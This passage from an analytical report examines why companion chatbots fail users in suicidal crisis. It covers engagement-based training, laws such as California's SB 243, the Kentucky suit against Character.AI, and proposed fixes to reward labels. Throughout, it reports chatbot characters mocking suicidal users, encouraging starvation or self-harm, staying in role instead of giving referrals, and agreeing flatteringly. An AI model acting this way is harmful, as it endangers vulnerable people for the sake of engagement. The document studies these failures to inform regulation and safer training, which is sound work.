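The studies offer ways to distinguish the engagement explanation from three others.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Engagement incentives | Training on engagement makes crisis replies worse, and referrals suffer more than sympathy because they send users away |
| Missed indirect signals | Replies improve when the user states the danger plainly |
| Safeguards weaken in long chats | The same message gets a good reply early on and a bad one later |
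| A general tendency to agree | Assistants without characters fail too, by going along with what the user seems to want |

Missed signals can explain the end of Setzer's last conversation, but not much else. His chatbot character had earlier asked him outright about suicide. In the simulated crises, the Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in 17% to 28% of those about a plan. If missed signals were the explanation, the rate should have been higher for a plan.

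The scoring rule exaggerates that fall. A chatbot normally earned full recognition by responding with suitable seriousness to at least 60% of the risky messages, but missing a single message about a plan lowered its score to partial recognition, however well it handled the rest. But the rule doesn't affect harmful flags, which also rose sharply once there was a plan. Among the assistants, recognition was only weakly associated with safer replies (its correlation with harmful ones was −0.165). Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still received five or more harmful flags in 82.5%.

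The model may instead detect the words about suicide but treat them as part of the plot. Marcus seems to have done this when he narrated the user's plan in the third person, as a novelist would. If so, a user who stepped out of the story and said "this is really me" should get a better answer, though the RoleFUZZER results on safety signals suggest that even this might not be enough.

Bad replies do not seem to require a long conversation. The therapist character mocked a simulated father on turn 5, when he first mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the best friend character embellished another version of his story on turn 8. Longer conversations may still make replies worse. Setzer talked to his character for months and Pierre talked to his for six weeks, while the simulated users stopped at 20 turns. In the clinicians' test by Judd and colleagues, replies included fewer invitations to keep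 talking as a conversation went on, but the fictional clients also disclosed more risk at each turn, so length may not have been the cause. None of these studies sent the same crisis message to the same chatbot at the beginning and end of a long relationship.

The evidence for a general tendency to agree is stronger. This tendency could explain Grok's results and many of the harmful replies in the GPT-4o logs. It is also the most natural reading of *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT rather than a companion product. His parents' claims are allegations, as Garcia's were, but the case shows that such accusations can arise even when a chatbot has no fictional role.

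But a tendency to agree with users cannot explain why the therapist character sneered at a suicidal man's drinking, which was not what he wanted to hear. The tendency is not inevitable either, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Grok in the same test. Where a model does agree too readily, commercial pressure may be the reason. OpenAI thought that training on users' ratings had probably contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. The fact that assistants can also be too agreeable is therefore evidence against the problem being unique to companion characters, but not against the idea that rewarding approval causes it.

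Companions differ most clearly from a merely agreeable assistant in how often they give referrals. The four assistants together gave a referral in all but about eight of their 240 conversations with users who had a plan. Even if all eight omissions were Grok's, it gave a referral in about 52 of its 60 conversations. Grok often combined a helpline with replies that normalised the wish to die, whereas the companions seldom offered a helpline. We would expect this pattern if companions had an incentive to keep users engaged.

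Role-play training could also keep a character in role when a user signals crisis. Novels and fan fiction contain few helpline numbers, so a model that learns role-play from them has few examples of a character giving one. In the experiments behind SaRFT, training on a character's lines weakened refusals without any engagement signal. Companies may also have told their characters to stay in role, or relied on a pop-up to provide a helpline number. To find out whether the engagement incentive has an effect of its own, researchers would have to change the reward and keep the model, the character and the crisis messages the same.

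Outsiders could attempt this with Chai's 2023 system, because the company released its reward models. They could send GPT-J the same simulated crises twice, once using its first reply and once using the reply the reward model ranked highest of four. With 480 conversations in each group, the difference in referral rates would have a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points. The original GPT-J might offer referrals too rarely for selection to reduce them further, so the researchers should repeat the test with a model that has safety training. If the reward model made no difference there either, the companions' missing referrals would need another explanation.

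## Laws and training changes that alter the incentive

Researchers have not yet isolated the effect of engagement rewards on crisis replies, but lawmakers and companies can already act. Some measures require chatbots to interrupt the role-play but don't change the company's incentive to avoid interruptions. Others change that incentive by penalizing failed crisis replies or changing what training rewards.

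### California's SB 243

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many conversations. To run one, an operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis line when they express suicidal thoughts. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors of this at least every three hours and suggest that they take a break.

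Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. At Character.AI's August 2026 revenue of 44 cents per user per month, an average user would take about 190 years to bring in $1,000. Having no protocol could be expensive, but the law does less about poor replies from a company that has a protocol. If a banner with a crisis number appears while Corin continues the romance beneath it, the company has probably met the referral requirement, and a reward model trained on engagement would still give the romantic reply a higher score.

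The law could also discourage good replies. The simplest way to prevent content about suicide is to block every reply that mentions it, but that would also block Corin's question about whether his captain is thinking of killing herself. From July 2027, operators must report their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. A company can raise that number with false alarms, and it does not have to estimate how many people in danger it missed.

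An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing the incentive. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the bill would require companies to ban reward systems that encourage use and to carry out regular audits. The final text contains neither requirement. The ban covered rewards a chatbot gives a user at unpredictable intervals, such as a sudden burst of affection, not the scores a company gives its model in training. However, the draft also required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more engagement or use, which might have covered characters trained to lengthen conversations.

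### New York's law and the three-hour reminder

New York's companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and must refer users to crisis services. They must also tell every user, not only minors, that the companion is not human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues. The average session in the chats Zhang and colleagues collected was about 100 messages, which may take well under three hours, so many users would see only the first notice.

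The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. A 30-day violation could therefore bring a penalty of up to $450,000, about 8.5% of what Character.AI took in during August 2026. As in California, a company can avoid the penalty by running a protocol and showing the notices, without changing how it trains its characters. Some researchers also doubt that the notices help users who are attached to a chatbot.

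Laws like these can still weaken the incentive indirectly. A company that interrupts its users voluntarily may lose them to a rival that doesn't. If every service in the state must show the same notices, users have less reason to switch, and the first company to add them is no longer at a disadvantage. This works only if the state enforces the law against small apps as well as famous ones.

### Limits on engagement in Washington and China

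Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It includes crisis and disclosure rules and bars operators from using manipulative techniques to prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found replies of this kind in their audit of farewells. It is less clear that the bill covers the tactic that kept people chatting longest in their experiment, a hint that the character has one more thing to say. Oregon also passed a companion chatbot law in 2026 that lets injured users sue.

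China's rules on human-like AI interaction services came into force on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft for comment in December 2025, and several of its provisions dealt directly with engagement:

- Providers could not make addiction, or the replacement of a user's social life, a design goal.
- Companionship services had to offer an easy way out and could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave.
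- Providers needed separate consent before training a model on a user's conversations.
- If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

(These are the draft's terms, which the final version may have changed.)

The consent rule would affect a method like Chai's most directly. Chai gets free training labels from what users do next, and a company that had to ask for consent first would have fewer of them. The ban on addictive design goals is broader but harder to enforce, because a company can say it aims to entertain. A regulator would need internal documents showing which measures the company used to choose between models.

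In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters and test for harm to children. Chai and Luka were not among them. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry does not itself change what a company gains from a long conversation, but it could provide internal evidence that outsiders lack.

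### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* lists five claims, which cover deceptive practices, the use of children's data, two sets of privacy protections and unjust enrichment.

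The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". He targets the company's own decisions about training, filters and design, partly to avoid a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The complaint also alleges that the founders knew in 2022 that the product was not ready, and quotes one of them, Noam Shazeer, saying in 2023 that he wanted to build it and "launch as fast as we can". That is evidence of haste, but it doesn't show that the company rewarded characters for keeping people in conversation.

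Much of the original complaint was blacked out, and Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times published Reuters' account of it as *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. The newly visible allegations concern chats from 2025. In one, a character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and advised them to starve. In another, a character encouraged a user who was considering cutting themselves. A user also complained to the company's help centre in March 2025 that a character had turned aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The circumstances of these chats are unclear.

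Reuters describes no internal engagement data. One of the blacked-out paragraphs comes just after a statement that the company tracked use by platform and age group, so it probably contained user numbers rather than results of tests on what keeps people chatting. The insults also fit the engagement theory poorly, since being told to jump off a bridge would make few users stay longer. The theory better fits another allegation in the complaint, reported by Bloomberg Government, that a minor mentioned an intention to die more than 50 times without the product trying to connect her with help.

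Character.AI called user safety its highest priority and said it had gone "much further than the law requires" for minors, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't, as described in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026). Because this was one reporter's test, made after the company had added crisis tools, it is weak evidence of how the product behaved in 2025.

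The suit was still open in October. Coleman wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, and WKMS reports a request for $2,000 per count. The deterrent effect of that penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. Five claims would come to $10,000, while one violation for each of 10,000 Kentucky users would be $20 million. Surrendering profits addresses the incentive more directly because it takes away what the company earned from the conduct.

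### Ending open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, and it did so that November. This changed the incentive more than a pop-up could, because the company has nothing to gain from prolonging conversations that minors can no longer have. The company also gave up any advertising and subscription revenue those users would have brought in.

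Kentucky alleges that users can easily evade the restriction with a false birth date, and that a feature called Stories still lets minors set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. A coalition of 40 attorneys general raised the concern in bankruptcy court that a new owner could reverse the limits because they are voluntary, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

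Published figures do not isolate the effect on use. Monthly users fell from more than 20 million in 2025 to about 12 million in October 2026, if both figures measure the same thing. About 10% of the company's American accounts have a declared age under 18. If the share was similar worldwide, losing every declared minor would explain only about a quarter of the fall, though teenagers may have been more active than adults.

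Revenue grew despite the restriction on minors. PYMNTS put it at about $30 million a year in July 2025, and the company hoped to reach $50 million by the end of that year. The company took in $5.3 million in August 2026, equivalent to about $64 million a year, or roughly double the July 2025 figure. Revenue might have grown faster if minors could still chat.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of Character.AI

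Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court process for reorganising or selling a company, on 12 October 2026. CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reports assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million. According to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, the company cited lawsuits, investigations, the cost of computing and specialist staff, a business model that had not become profitable, and the loss of its founders to Google. These accounts do not show that safety measures caused the bankruptcy, and computing alone cost more than the company earned.

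By then the company had begun to shift from chat to microdramas, which are short serial videos, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026). Realtid reports that 66 of the company's 86 employees had also left for Disney, which was expected to pay them $180 million over three years.

The court approved the rules for an auction on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). An affiliate of the private equity firm Octave backed an opening bid of $10 million for the platform, Russ (2026) reports in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a separate licence for $20 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section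 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

Smirks and Pangs will receive the models, characters and adult users' chat histories. The company says no under-18 accounts will transfer and the buyer is committed to high safety standards. Accounts of minors who gave a false age would presumably transfer with the adults' accounts. In November the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, appointed an ombudsman to protect consumers' privacy in the sale. On 3 December the ombudsman and the attorneys general asked for a seven-day delay to the approval hearing, scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, puts the two sales at $44.7 million. That is less than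 the total of the company's figures, perhaps because it excludes some of the non-cash consideration. The company expected to close both deals around 31 December.

Bankruptcy limits how much lawsuits can weaken the incentive to keep chatbots in character. A state can usually continue a consumer-protection case against a bankrupt company, but it must collect any money through the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors. If a company has $50 million in assets, a $500 million judgment costs its owners no more than a $50 million one. Companies that are already losing money therefore have less reason to spend on preventing a lawsuit that may come years later.

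Another remedy would take away the benefit of the training. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued for pausing the sale until the court knew how the company had built its models. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains on users' interactions. On 20 November, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with data collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's weight-loss programme.

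A company that expected such an order would gain little from training on minors' chats. Character.AI's loss might be modest, though, because it could start again from open models. PYMNTS reports that the company stopped developing its own models after its founders left and began using open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others.

### Taking crisis turns out of engagement data

A company can also change the incentive inside its own training. The simplest way is to stop treating what users do in a crisis as approval or disapproval. Let cᵢ equal 1 if the user has given a crisis signal before reply i, and 0 otherwise. If ℓ measures the reward model's error on one reply, the company trains the reward model to reduce

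Error = Σ (1 − cᵢ) × ℓ(yᵢ, R(rᵢ)), summed over every reply i

One training change is to give zero weight to every reply after a crisis signal, so that the character is not penalized when a user leaves to call a crisis line. The company should also exclude the last reply or two before the signal, since Chai's continuation rule can lower their scores when the user leaves.

Besides removing these replies, the company would have to switch to a different scorer after a crisis signal if the same reward model still ranks candidate replies during a crisis. Otherwise, the model would score the candidates by what it had learned from ordinary role-play, where breaks in character are mostly disclaimers and refusals.

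### Labelling a sound referral as a success

A company can keep the crisis replies and correct their labels. Let gᵢ equal 1 if reply i meets a clinical standard, such as the five-part codebook that Judd and colleagues used, and 0 if it doesn't. The new label is

y′ᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ + cᵢ × gᵢ

In ordinary chat this is the old engagement label. In a crisis it ignores whether the user kept writing.

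| Reply to a user who says she wants to die | What she does next | Continuation label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows concern, invites her to talk and gives a crisis line | Closes the app | 0 | 1 |
| Carries on with the romance | Keeps writing | 1 | 0 |
| Does everything in the first row, in the character's voice | Keeps writing | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses curtly | Closes the app | 0 | 0 |

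The corrected label rewards a good answer whether or not the character leaves the role. If a company wanted breaks in particular, best-of-N selection would then work in its favour. When the reward model always ranks a break first, the app shows one unless every candidate stays in role:

P(break shown) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If half of the candidate replies break character (q = 0.5) and the reward model ranks breaks first, choosing from 4 candidates (N = 4) shows the user a break 93.75% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If the reward model ranks breaks last, the figure falls to 6.25%. When only 10% of candidates break character and breaks rank first, the user sees a break 34.4% of the time with 4 candidates and 81.5% with 16. The reward model can't select a crisis referral if the chat model never writes one, so the chat model's training would have to change too, perhaps with added crisis dialogues or a penalty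 like SaRFT's.

Someone has to decide gᵢ, and clinicians agreed more closely on whether a reply gave a specific resource than on whether it recognised the risk. A reward model trained on their judgments might therefore reward giving a telephone number more reliably than recognising the risk, and the characters might give the number and then carry on with the conversation as before.

### Maximising engagement under a cap on failures

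A company could instead set a limit on crisis failures and pursue engagement only within it. If π is the model's way of replying, E(π) its expected engagement, F(π) the probability that it fails a user in crisis, and ε the highest failure rate the company will accept, the aim is to

maximise E(π) subject to F(π) ≤ ε

In practice, developers can train the model on a combined score,

E(π) − λ × [F(π) − ε]

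and adjust λ, the weight on failures, after each round:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × [F(π) − ε])

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the cap is 1%, the model fails in 5% of test crises and η is 10. Then λ rises by 0.4, and it keeps rising until the failures fall to the cap. With a fixed penalty, a sufficiently large gain in engagement can outweigh the harm. Under a cap it can't, provided that training finds a model that satisfies it.

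The cap has to apply to crises, not to all conversations. If 1 conversation in 300 involves a crisis, a model could fail every one of them and still have an overall failure rate of 0.33%, below a cap of 0.5%. An average across crises can also hide a badly served group. Williams and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully towards 2% of users, and a model that failed only a group of that size could meet a 2% cap. Separate caps for different characters and kinds of user would help.

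A cap on the failure rate must count withdrawing from the user as a failure, or the model could meet it by refusing to talk to anyone in distress. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 independent test crises without a failure for each group it wants to check. The companion products that Liao and colleagues tested fell far short of this standard, giving no crisis referral in about 82% of conversations with users who had a suicide plan.

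Meta has reported the closest thing to these changes. It removes unsafe conversations before choosing training examples for its characters, and its AI assistant has a separate reward model for safety. Chai says it is using training to improve crisis replies, but it has not said whether it corrects its engagement labels or caps failures. According to Jones, Character.AI has disclosed that it filters its training data, but not whether it treats crisis replies differently.

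### What false alarms cost

All of these training changes depend on recognising a crisis, and mistakes would teach characters to interrupt fiction. If a company used the classifier from the earlier illustration to correct its labels, about 84% of the corrections would come from dark role-play rather than real crises. Its characters might learn to offer a helpline whenever someone in a story was threatened.

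Human review could remove many of these errors. False alarms may also be rarer than in the illustration. Moore and colleagues rejected only 12 of 81 flagged messages, though their logs came mostly from an assistant. But review costs money and gives strangers access to some of the most private messages people send.

The lost revenue is probably smaller than companies fear. In the illustration, 90 people in danger and about 460 people writing fiction saw a notice. If they were all average users, each worth $10.56 over two years, and all of them left for good, the company would lose about $5,800. That is $65 for each person in danger who saw a notice, including $54 from false alarms. At California's minimum of $1,000 per violation, the company would recover this loss if the notices prevented one successful claim for every 15 such people. Far fewer users would leave in practice, but subscribers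 are worth more than average, and users who write dark fiction may be more likely to subscribe.

A company can reduce the cost further by having the character ask before the app interrupts. When the captain writes that she does not want to wake up tomorrow, Corin could ask whether she means herself or the story. If she says it is the story, the voyage continues after one extra line. If she says she means herself, or does not answer clearly, he can ask about suicide and the app can show the crisis line. A second constraint could keep mistaken breaks below a chosen rate δ:

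P(break | no crisis) ≤ δ

A question asked in character would not count as a break, so the model could check on ambiguous messages often without reaching that limit.
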